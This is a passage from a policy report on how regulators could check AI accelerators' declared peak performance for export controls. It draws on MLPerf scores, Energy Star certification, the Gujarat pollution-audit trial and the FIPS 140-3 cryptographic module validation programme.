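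The balance of interests works less well when many submitters are on the same side. Koparkar names 19 organisations that submitted results on NVIDIA systems in November. Each has its own vote, because MLCommons makes companies share a vote only if they are affiliated, and a customer or reseller is not an affiliate. Many of these companies also sell AMD systems, and Google designs its own chips, so they would not always side with NVIDIA. However, outsiders cannot check how they vote because the votes are confidential.

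Vendors also help to write the tests. According to MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, NVIDIA and Krai employees led work on the text-to-video test, and a Dell employee and an AMD employee created an object-detection test for images. All four companies submit results. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reported that NVIDIA was helping to develop MLPerf Endpoints, where it now claims the lead on every agentic test. Vendor involvement may be unavoidable, since few other people know how to write such tests, and MLCommons does seek outside advice on new ones. But it would be harder to defend if a company's right to export depended on the score.

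For export controls, the larger problem is that MLPerf reviewers look for results that are too fast. A vendor that wanted a low official figure could enter a system with untuned software or a slow clock. No MLPerf rule requires submitters to do their best, so a rival would have no rule to cite in an objection. The vendor could also choose not to enter.

Competitors have a motive to expose a chip whose performance is understated. If NVIDIA sold an accelerator in China on the basis of an understated TPP, AMD would lose sales there to a product that should have needed a licence. BIS could therefore publish each chip's declared TPP with the calculation behind it and invite challenges, much as the TPC does for 60 days. Rivals would not have the design files, but they could take the chip apart and count its compute units. They would be less help where they all gain from the same lenient reading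 of a rule, for instance on whether units disabled by firmware should count.

### One accelerator's score against its peak

In April 2026 NVIDIA entered four GB300 systems with 288 Blackwell Ultra accelerators between them. StorageReview reported that they generated 2,494,310 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 in the offline scenario. For each accelerator, that is:

2,494,310 ÷ 288 ≈ 8,661 tokens per second

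DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, which according to MLCommons uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Each of those parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic rate is about:

8,661 × 37 billion × 2 ≈ 641 trillion operations per second

NVIDIA specifies a dense 4-bit peak of about 15,000 trillion operations per second for the accelerator. On these assumptions, the accelerator achieved 4.3 percent of its peak. In the server scenario, the same systems produced 1,555,110 tokens per second, or 2.7 percent of peak.

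The estimate leaves out the work of processing the prompts and relating each token to earlier ones. Even if including that work doubled the total, the offline share would be under 9 percent. The estimate also assumes that most of the arithmetic was done at 4 bits. Measured against the 8-bit peak of about 5,000 trillion, the offline share would be 13 percent.

These percentages are low because an accelerator generating text has to keep fetching parameters from memory and exchanging data with its neighbours, and its arithmetic units wait while it does so. The low figures do not mean that NVIDIA did badly. Training usually keeps the arithmetic units much busier, and a test that only multiplied large matrices would come closer still to the peak.

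The accelerator's TPP is about 60,000 (15,000 × 4), nearly three times BIS's limit of 21,000. An official who calculated TPP from the offline score would get about 2,560, close to the H20's TPP. That figure is too low to be much use as a lower bound on the peak. If NVIDIA had declared a TPP of 6,000, a tenth of the real figure, this MLPerf result would not have contradicted it.

### MLPerf scores as a legal threshold

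Some researchers have nevertheless proposed using such scores in regulation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want chipmakers to report their production of high-performance AI chips to a global registry. They suggest defining those chips by standardised technical benchmarks "such as those offered by MLPerf", and having a group of governments and technical agencies set the thresholds. They also list MLPerf as a possible measure for production quotas.

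A benchmark reflects more of what makes a chip useful, such as the extra memory that sets the H200 apart from the H100. A regulator concerned about how many users a chip can serve would learn more from an inference score than from the chip's theoretical peak performance.

But the comparison between two chips can change enormously with the test. For Vera Rubin and the GB300, NVIDIA's published figures give these ratios:

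| Test | Vera Rubin's speed per accelerator, relative to the GB300 |
|---|---|
| Training a recommendation model | 1.4 times |
| Training an image generator (FLUX.1) | 1.5 times |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2 times |
| Running agents on Kimi K3, a large open model | 28 times |

The last ratio compares the systems' tokens per second per accelerator (41,414 divided by 32, and 2,210 divided by 48). It is one of the provisional results and applies only when each user receives at least 50 tokens per second. Under that condition, the GB300 system handled 48 requests at a time and Vera Rubin handled 1,024. A regulator that based its threshold on this test would place the two products in different classes, while one that used the recommendation test might treat them as nearly equal.

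Scores also rise after a chip goes on sale. HardverFokusz.hu reports that software improvements raised NVIDIA's performance by up to 1.6 times between the April and September inference rounds. A chip that was 30 percent below a threshold in April could have been over it by September, when customers already had thousands of them, even though its hardware and TPP had not changed.

MLPerf tests do not last long. By version 5.0 of the training suite, MLCommons had dropped 10 of the 17 tests it had used, including the one based on GPT-3. Replacing tests keeps the suite relevant for buyers, but a regulator would need a new threshold each time, and would have to retest old chips or convert their scores.

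Al Ramiah and colleagues make a related argument about limits on training. They prefer plain counts of operations because measures that involve memory and links between chips are too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. Their objection applies more strongly to an MLPerf score, which depends on memory, links, software and the number of chips in the system.

Governments could make testing compulsory, which would bring in the missing Huawei and Amazon chips. They would then have to decide who tunes the software, since a vendor hoping for a low score would have no reason to tune it well. An independent laboratory could do it instead, but would probably take months to match the vendor's engineers on an unfamiliar chip.

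A high score could still serve as evidence against a company. If a vendor publishes an MLPerf score far better than its chip's declared TPP would allow, the declaration is false. A regulator could also add chips to a registry when their scores pass a certain level, without exempting any chip because its score is low or missing. But companies with chips near that level might stop submitting results, and buyers would lose that information too.

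MLPerf's published code may be more valuable to a regulator than its scores. After each round, anyone can download the software that vendors tuned for their own hardware. A laboratory testing H200s for export could run NVIDIA's code on them and compare the results with those NVIDIA published. If the chips were much faster, the laboratory would have good reason to suspect that they were a different model or had different settings. Matching results would still not prove the chips' peak performance.

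## Who chooses and pays the tester: Energy Star and the Gujarat audit trial

An exporter that uses the H200 route chooses and pays its own laboratory. None of these laboratories' certificates seem to be public, so it is hard to tell whether this arrangement makes them lenient. Better evidence comes from household appliances and factory pollution. The US government based its energy label, Energy Star, mainly on manufacturers' own figures for almost twenty years before it began to require outside tests. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of 473 factories, and compared the auditors' readings with independent ones.

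### Energy Star when manufacturers declared their own results

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992 as a voluntary label for efficient computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy (DOE) joined in 1996. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Energy Star Program* (2010) that more than 2,400 manufacturers had put the label on over 40,000 models by 2009.

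For most products, the manufacturer filled in a form with the model's energy use and certified that it met the Energy Star specification. Compact fluorescent bulbs needed test results from an accredited laboratory, but refrigerators did not. For electronics and office equipment, an automated system approved applications, and a person looked at one only if the system flagged an unusual number. EPA's inspector general had reported in 2007 that no evidence showed self-certification worked.

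A manufacturer gained by understating its product's energy use, much as a chip exporter near a threshold gains by understating TPP. The label was valuable because federal agencies generally had to buy products with it or a similar federal designation, and households could often claim tax credits or rebates. But the market helped Energy Star more than BIS can expect it to help with chips, because a buyer misled about a refrigerator's efficiency pays higher electricity bills.

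### The undercover test of 2010

Between June 2009 and March 2010, GAO tested the system undercover. It invented four manufacturers, which consisted of websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, and no official called or visited them. GAO then applied for the label for 20 invented products:

| | Approved | Rejected | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
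| No outside verification required | 14 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Outside verification required | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All products | 15 | 2 | 3 | 20 |

Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock 18 inches high. EPA officials said that probably nobody had read GAO's description of the clock, because the energy figures were plausible. GAO claimed that its dehumidifier was 20 percent more efficient than the best one on the market. That prompted an email asking whether the figure was right, and Energy Star approved the product after GAO said it was.

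The four products that needed outside verification are the most relevant to chip testing. GAO claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute, a trade body, had tested its ventilating fan. Officials checked with the institute, which had never seen the fan, and rejected the application. They also rejected a fluorescent bulb that lacked certification from a designated laboratory. For a room air cleaner, they asked only the manufacturer whether the product met the required safety standard and accepted its emailed confirmation, although the picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. For a string of decorative lights, GAO submitted results from an invented laboratory and never got an answer.

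Four cases are very few, but the lesson is easy to apply. Under the H200 rule, BIS gets the laboratory's certificate from the exporter, which has the most to gain from a forged or altered one. BIS could ask the laboratory directly whether it issued the certificate and what it found.

GAO's test showed how easily a dishonest company could get the label, but not how many companies were dishonest. Around the same time, DOE was testing common household appliances it bought off the shelf, and Architect Magazine reported that 98 percent of labelled products in a recent audit complied. Most manufacturers were probably honest, or at least wary of their competitors, since some manufacturers tested each other's appliances. Complaints from competitors had led DOE to challenge LG over how it tested certain refrigerators, and DOE later ordered the company to remove the label from some of them.

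Officials also told GAO that the threat of prosecution deterred false claims. But the warning on the application forms cited the wrong part of the US Code, and some forms had no warning.

### Certification bodies and yearly retests

EPA had been planning independent tests since December 2009, and the undercover results presumably helped speed them up. In April 2010 the agencies dropped automated approval and began requiring laboratory reports. The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) says that since 2011 an EPA-recognised laboratory has had to test each product and a separate certification body has had to certify it.

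Energy Star does not always require an independent laboratory. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* explained that a manufacturer can use its own unaccredited laboratory if it joins a scheme in which others witness or supervise the tests. The certification body must assess the laboratory before accepting its data. This compromise is sensible for manufacturers with expensive specialised equipment, and it might suit chip testing, where the manufacturer often has the best facilities.

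The certification body retests some certified models every year. Energy Star requires it to cover at least 10 percent of the models in most categories and 5 percent in others, including computers and servers. EPA can nominate up to half of the models to be tested, for example because they sell well or have failed before, and the certification body picks the rest at random. It obtains the products itself and sends them to a third-party laboratory. If a product fails, the certification body must tell EPA within two business days, according to Energy Star's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities*. The manufacturer can dispute the result before EPA disqualifies the model.

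The manufacturer still pays for these Energy Star retests but no longer chooses the sample. The certification body still has some conflict of interest, because a failed retest can suggest that it was wrong to certify the product, and a manufacturer that dislikes strict retests can presumably switch to another body. DOE runs a separate programme that avoids this problem because the government pays. That programme targets products with a poor record, new technology or known faults rather than testing at random.

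### Failure rates, and the label's position in 2026

The certification bodies retested 1,218 models in 2023, and EPA disqualified 74. Lighting products accounted for most of the disqualifications, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024):

| | Models tested | Models disqualified | Disqualified per 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps, light fittings and light strings | 132 | 45 | 34 |
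| All other products | 1,086 | 29 | 2.7 |
| Total | 1,218 | 74 | 6.1 |

The ratios are approximate because some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year. That may explain why EPA disqualified 18 lamps when the laboratories had tested only 21. EPA also nominated many of the models for testing, some because they looked suspicious, so the overall rate can't be applied to every labelled product. For the same reason, the fall from 98 percent compliance before the reform to 94 percent in 2023 does not mean manufacturers became less honest.

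Still, each of these models had a label, and most presumably had a certificate based on a laboratory test. The retests found 74 that should not have kept the label. This is fairly good evidence that products tested before sale need to be tested again afterwards, even if most failures were due to careless production or a change of components.

The laboratories tested only nine computer servers, and EPA disqualified none. If those nine had been a random sample, up to 28 percent of labelled servers could have been non-compliant, at 95 percent confidence. Small product categories need a higher rate of retesting. There are far fewer models of AI accelerator than of server, so a regulator could retest every accelerator model.

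A plan to abolish Energy Star became public in early 2025, but the programme survived. On 3 March 2026 EPA agreed to hand the main responsibility to DOE, and the two agencies expect to finish the transfer by July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026). Congress has set aside at least $33 million for EPA's part of the programme this fiscal year. But Contracting Business' *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* (2026) reported that staff cuts have slowed the certification of new products. The Congressional Research Service notes that EPA has not worked on updating its specifications since early 2025, and that some testing agreements are with EPA alone and will need changes. Supporters were still hopeful about the move, according to Freedman's *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (2026). A chip-testing scheme would also depend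 on steady government funding and staff, even if manufacturers paid for the tests.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Energy Star changed several things at once for everyone, so we cannot tell from it what would have happened without the reform. The Gujarat trial had a comparison group. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

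Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure water and air pollution, and report to the factory and the regulator. To guard against conflicts of interest, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, an audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

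These rules did not work well. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly looked at them.

The researchers took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to file such audits, and randomly put 233 of them under a new system with four parts:

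1. The researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

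The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator.

### Fewer false reports, and less pollution

In the ordinary system, the back-checks found 56 percent of readings within the legal limit. The auditors wrongly reported another 29 percent as within the limit. Under the new system, that share fell by about 80 percent, to about 5 percent.

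The readings for dust from boiler chimneys show how the auditors did it:

| Share of dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors in the ordinary system seem to have invented figures just below the limit, which made the factory look compliant without attracting attention. The new system reduced this a lot but did not end it.

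The new system paid more and might have attracted better auditors, so Duflo and colleagues looked at several firms that worked in both systems at once and compared each firm's reports under the two. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. Their staff evidently knew how to measure pollution, and did so when the rules rewarded it.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison group. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the overall difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.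 The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many of them stayed over the limit. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst polluters.

Accurate readings changed what the Gujarat factories did because the regulator received them and was known to act on them. Under export controls, BIS may never hear of a failed H200 test, so an accurate test might change nothing.

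### Why the trial cannot separate the parts

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once. To measure the effect of random assignment alone, the researchers would have needed another group of factories with randomly assigned auditors but no central fund or back-checks, and more groups to test the other changes. They did not have enough factories for this.

The parts also depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would get more work even if someone occasionally checked its readings. If no one checked the readings, an assigned auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the figures, or accept a bribe from the factory. And if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, an honest auditor would lose money.

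The trial also provides some weaker evidence about individual parts of the new system. When bonus pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system immediately rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. Duflo and colleagues think the bonuses caused this, but they did not randomise the timing, so another change at the same time could have contributed. They also have tentative evidence that auditors in the ordinary system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their factories, which suggests that the fear of another visit has an effect of its own.

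Higher pay probably achieved little by itself. The researchers cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually start to collude with auditors. About nine in ten of the factories made textiles, and the results could differ in other industries or countries.

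### Why chips differ from factories and refrigerators

In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the limit was a sign of false reporting. BIS cannot conclude the same from a chip certified at 20,900 TPP, because NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall just below the limit that applied to it, and a sensible designer will do so again. The Gujarat researchers considered a similar innocent explanation, that factories spent just enough on pollution control to comply, and rejected it only because the back-checks did not show the same cluster. BIS would also need a second measurement to tell careful design from a false figure.

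That second measurement is easier with chips in one way. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings. A chip stays much the same, so a laboratory can store it securely and pass it to another laboratory a year later. If both use the same firmware, cooling and software, a large difference between their results needs an explanation.

But the auditors in Gujarat measured the quantity that the law limits, while a speed test gives only a lower bound on TPP. Two laboratories could get the same result and both understate the chip's TPP, so a useful back-check would have to repeat the examination of the chip's design.

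Perhaps only a few laboratories can do such work. The Gujarat researchers had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, enough to assign them at random. With only two chip laboratories, each would know that the other was checking its work, and with one, random assignment would be impossible. A possible advantage of a small market is that a well-known laboratory has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but think recent American experience shows that reputation is not enough without oversight. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A laboratory that got most of its income from NVIDIA would be in a similar position to the company-paid agency.

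Chips cost far more than dishwashers, but they can still be used after a speed test, and a laboratory would have to destroy only one or two to examine the silicon.

Specially prepared samples are a bigger problem. Chips of the same model vary a little, and a maker could send a laboratory its slowest ones, or load them with firmware that slows them down. Energy Star deals with this by buying products without the maker's help. That is difficult to do with accelerators because makers sell most of them to data centres and server companies, and usually know who the customer is. A laboratory could instead take chips from a data centre picked at random, or buy them through a server company. For exports, it could open the crates and choose the chips itself.

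Even this would not catch a chip designed to perform differently during a test. According to GAO, Consumer Reports and DOE's inspector general had found that appliance makers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. Firmware could likewise slow a chip down when it detected a familiar test program, so the laboratory would have to vary the programs or examine the firmware.

### A scheme with assigned laboratories

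BIS could keep a list of qualified laboratories and draw one at random for each new chip model. That laboratory would examine the design in depth and keep the job for several years, since learning an unfamiliar chip takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, giving the example of a financial auditor who has to learn a client's books. Exporters would pay into a common fund, and BIS would use it to pay the laboratory a fixed fee whatever it found. For each shipment, the laboratory would pick its own sample and report every result, including failures, directly to BIS.

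The fee has to cover the cost of the testing. Low fees were a warning sign in Gujarat, and BIS could check for them now. If an exporter paid its laboratory much less than it costs to test a representative sample, the laboratory probably did not test one.

A second laboratory would repeat a random fifth of the examinations as back-checks, without seeing the first laboratory's results. If exporters had sent the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong through the United States in shipments of 10,000, there would have been about 12 back-checks. A laboratory that signed ten false certificates would have an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them back-checked (1 − 0.8^10), but with only two false certificates the chance would be 36 percent. BIS should probably have all the design examinations back-checked, because they would be few and important.

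The back-checker should not compete with the original tester for work. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges audited a different class of factory, so they had no clients to win or lose among the factories they back-checked. A national laboratory could back-check chip figures, and a university might too, unless it relied on free hardware from the manufacturer.

Bonuses for accuracy need more care, because if BIS rewarded two laboratories for agreeing with each other, both could copy the datasheet and collect the bonus. BIS could test the laboratories as GAO tested Energy Star, by submitting chips with figures it knows are false. For example, it could use the maker's own management software to lower the clock speed of a faster model, then submit it with the H200's specifications. A laboratory that ran only a speed test might pass the chip, but one that looked at the dies or the clock settings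 would not.

| Part of the scheme | Evidence for it | Main difficulty with chips |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned laboratories | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package | Few laboratories to draw from |
| Pooled, fixed fees | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package | Thorough examination costs more than a speed test |
| Back-checks | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package, with tentative signs of a separate effect | Must cover the design as well as speed |
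| Pay for accuracy | Stronger hints of a separate effect, but not randomised | Laboratories may agree on a wrong datasheet |
| Samples chosen without the maker | Energy Star's retests find failures, but without a comparison group | Few chips on open sale |
| Checking certificates with the laboratory | Officials who asked the tester caught GAO's invented fan | Hardly any |

Manufacturers would object most to being assigned a laboratory, because the laboratory would see their design files. A company that chooses its own laboratory can pick one it trusts and negotiate the terms, whereas a lottery might send AMD's files to a laboratory that also works for NVIDIA. The factories in Gujarat had fewer such secrets to protect. BIS could let a manufacturer reject a laboratory for a stated reason, but with only two or three laboratories on the list, a manufacturer could effectively choose its own by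 rejecting one or two.

BIS could start with back-checks, which the H200 rule already allows. Assigning laboratories and pooling their fees would require a change to the rule.

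## Government validation of laboratory reports: cryptographic modules in the United States and Canada

A government can also let the seller choose its laboratory and have officials review the laboratory's report before anyone may rely on it. The United States and Canada have done this since 1995 for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect the keys. A module can be a chip, a circuit board or a piece of software.

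The US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). They had validated more than 5,000 modules by April 2026, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. Vendors take part because US federal agencies that need encryption must use validated modules. NIST treats data protected by unvalidated modules as unencrypted.

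### From the laboratory to the certificate

The vendor hires a laboratory accredited through NIST's own programme. There were 23 of these laboratories worldwide in October 2025, according to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from the testing company Lightship Security (Lawlor, 2025). Each tester has to pass an exam.

The laboratory tests the module against the current version of a federal standard, FIPS 140-3. The standard's requirements are written as assertions, which are statements that must be true of the module. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), each assertion comes with a list of the evidence the vendor must supply and instructions for the tester. To check an encryption algorithm, for example, testers run it and compare the results with known answers. They also review source code and, at the higher security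 levels, physically test the hardware.

The laboratory then sends the CMVP its report and a signed recommendation. NIST's *Modules In Process* sets out the remaining steps:

1. For some types of submission, NIST collects a fee and does nothing more until it arrives.
2. Officials make a quick check and return any comments to the laboratory.
3. The module waits until reviewers are free.
4. The reviewers examine the documents and send the laboratory their comments.
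5. The laboratory answers, if necessary with more tests.
6. After a last check, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and publishes it.

BIS's H200 rule also lets the exporter hire the laboratory, but the two schemes differ in almost everything else:

| | Cryptographic modules | H200 exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's qualifications | Accreditation, and an exam for testers | Expertise, which the exporter judges first |
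| Test method | Item by item, in a published standard | The laboratory's choice |
| What officials receive | The test report and supporting documents | A certificate, by way of the exporter |
| Public record | Certificate, tested version and a description of the module | None so far |

The written test method probably matters most. A CMVP reviewer can tell that a laboratory skipped a test by comparing its report with the list of tests.

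The CMVP shares one weakness with the H200 rule. It has no detailed information about a module until the laboratory submits its report, so a vendor whose module fails can presumably drop it or try another laboratory without the government finding out.

### Fifteen months in a queue

According to Lawlor, in October 2025 testing took two to four months, but modules then spent another 13 to 15 months in the queue. He estimated that about 15 people ran the whole programme. They issued seven certificates in August and September, while 236 modules were in process. At that rate, clearing those modules would have taken more than five years.

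Two modules tracked by sec-certs spent most of their recorded time waiting for a reviewer. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel networking module covers 341 days, including 250 of waiting and 50 of review. For an Amazon security chip, sec-certs recorded 377 days, including 329 of waiting and 25 of review.

The NIST draft *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that testing and validation could take up to two years. It attributes the delays to limited staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documentation. The testing laboratory atsec noted in *Embracing ACMVP at a Crossroads* that NIST lost staff in the federal cuts of 2025. During the government shutdown that October, reviewers kept working, but the staff who process the fees did not.

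The delay kept federal buyers from using newer technology. The April 2025 release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, included two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The CMVP certified OpenSSL's module about 19 months later, according to Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026). Browsers outside regulated systems were already using such encryption.

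### Interim certificates and automation

In June 2024 the CMVP began issuing interim certificates, which were valid for two years instead of five. They provided less assurance because the reviews were less rigorous, as atsec acknowledged in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024). According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, the CMVP first dealt with vendors that accepted interim certificates and passed over those that wanted a full review.

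NIST says that the interim option "greatly ramped up" its processing. Lawlor found that it had not significantly shortened the wait. Both may be right, since the CMVP could have cleared many old reports while new ones still waited over a year. The option also postponed some of the work, because a certificate issued in September 2024 expired in September 2026 and the vendor then needed another one.

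In late 2025 the CMVP narrowed its reviews of some modules, such as software at the lowest security level. It aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of the year and eliminate it by mid-2026.

NIST is also automating part of the validation process. Under the system that Celi and colleagues describe, a laboratory enters the module's features, and NIST's server returns a list of the tests that apply. The laboratory submits its evidence in a standard format, and software immediately checks it for gaps. NIST is bringing the system into the live programme during 2026. Celi and colleagues still want a human reviewer to check that a submission makes sense, for example that nobody has submitted a network switch as software.

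The queue grew, then shrank. The July figures below come from FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that vets cloud services for federal use. The latest figures come from NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) and *IUT List* (2026).

| | Modules at laboratories | Modules in the government's process |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 243 | 236 |
| July 2026 | 234 | 285 |
| November 2026 | 226 | 181 |

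On 30 November only 13 of the 181 modules were waiting for a reviewer, and nine of those had waited less than five weeks. So the CMVP has come close to its goal, a few months late. It's hard to tell from outside how much of the gain came from working faster and how much from checking less.

### The deadline of September 2026

The recovery came too late for some vendors. After 21 September 2026, the CMVP moved all certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list. Agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems but not in new ones.

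FedRAMP let cloud providers switch to a module with a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep the old module, or start using a new one before its certificate arrived. Providers that chose either of the last two options had to record an open vulnerability. FedRAMP called the backlog NIST's issue and declined to help providers choose. The Election Assistance Commission, which oversees the testing of US voting systems, wrote in *Use of "Historical" FIPS modules* (2026) that the change was a challenge for its own testing.

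BIS would have a similar problem if it made government validation compulsory for AI chips and then fell behind. It would have to either delay exports that might be legal or let chips be exported without a certificate. Industry would press for the second option, and a temporary waiver could last for years.

### Validation and a yearly chip

NVIDIA and AMD aim to release new accelerators about once a year. If testing took three months and waiting in the queue took another 14, a chip submitted on its launch day would get its certificate five months after its successor went on sale.

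Apple updates its operating systems every autumn. On 30 November 2026, the encryption modules for the 2025 versions were still in the government's process, and the modules for the 2026 versions had been at a laboratory for over a month. Intel launched its Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake processors in autumn 2024. Their encryption modules joined the list of modules at laboratories in January 2026 and were still on it in late November, although Intel may simply have started late.

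An AI chip programme should be able to do better. There are far fewer new accelerators each year than cryptographic modules, so a staff of 15 might keep up. Reviewers could also start on the peak calculation once designers finish the chip's layout, well before it goes on sale. A delay would do less harm under a rule like the one for the H200, which had been on the market for over a year when BIS opened the route for exports to China.

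Updates are a more difficult problem. A CMVP certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. If the vendor patches the module, even to fix a security flaw, the patched version is not validated, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs*. The same rule for AI chips would require a new review for every firmware update, but ignoring updates would let a maker raise the clock speed after certification. The CMVP has separate procedures for security fixes and for changes that do not affect security, and a chip programme could have one for updates that do not change the clock limit or the disabled units.

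### The Infineon flaw

In September 2024 NinjaLab, a French security company, disclosed a flaw in the encryption software of security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. NinjaLab said the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme that also relies on licensed laboratories and government bodies. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists it among several flaws in products with FIPS certificates.

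If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent one-in-twenty chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was under 2 percent:

0.95^80 ≈ 0.017

The evaluations were probably not independent, because laboratories that use similar methods on products with the same software tend to miss the same flaws. Repeating a certification adds little unless someone examines the product differently, as NinjaLab did when it worked without a certifier's list.

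Certification can even introduce a flaw. 808bits cites a model of the YubiKey, a small device for secure logins, whose certified version was less secure than the consumer one. The self-tests that FIPS requires caused the flaw.

A TPP figure is easier to certify than security, because TPP is calculated from a handful of factors, while nobody can list every possible attack on a security chip. But nobody can list every way that firmware might switch on a chip's disabled units either, so a certifier who claims there is none could miss one for years.

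### Could the government test the chips itself?

BIS may already test H200s under its own rule, and officials could in principle do without private laboratories altogether. The equipment, the expertise and the legal powers exist within the US government, but in different places:

| Body | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Measurement scientists, microscopes for examining silicon, experience of accrediting laboratories | Power to block an export |
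| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST | Staff who test AI models and know the software that runs on accelerators | A hardware laboratory; its work is on models |
| National laboratories of the Energy Department | Tens of thousands of accelerators, benchmarking staff, some facilities for analysing chips | A role in export licensing |
| BIS | Power to demand records and refuse licences | A chip laboratory, as far as is publicly known |

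None of them seems to have a programme for certifying the peak performance of AI chips. The national laboratories are probably the closest to having the means. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, runs a supercomputer with more than 37,000 AMD accelerators, and its staff had to run speed tests to check that the machine performed as promised before they accepted it. To confirm a chip's peak, however, they would need the designer's records, as a private laboratory would.

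A small government team could examine the design of each new model, but testing samples from every shipment would take many more people, and BIS would struggle to pay them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe BIS as short of money and working with old technology. They think that even the $450 million in the president's budget request for 2027 would not be enough.

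### Dividing the work between BIS, exporters and auditors

Avellar and Grunewald would therefore give much of the checking to private companies. They study where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for, and assign the tasks roughly as follows:

| Task | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Trace a sample of chips through shipping documents | BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor |
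| Inspect a data centre, in person or by video | BIS or an auditor |
| Screen buyers for hidden owners | The exporter or an auditor |
| Compare a buyer's declared use with its business records | An auditor, ideally with local expertise |
| Review high-risk cases and decide what to do | BIS |

BIS would need to accredit the auditors, and it has no system for this yet. As in the CMVP, private parties would gather the evidence and officials would make the decision. But the exporter would do more of the checking itself, and Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods rely to some degree on documents that an exporter or chip owner could falsify.

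None of the methods measures a chip's speed. One of them, an audit of how much computing power a cloud company sells, requires that speed to be known already. The company would use the same calculation as the European Commission's hardware method, which starts from each chip's peak rate.

Another of their methods could help with performance figures. BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a US embassy or similar office, where staff would check the chips' identity. If BIS also had a laboratory read the firmware and clock settings of the returned chips, it could find out whether a buyer had lifted a limit after export, which a test before shipment cannot reveal.

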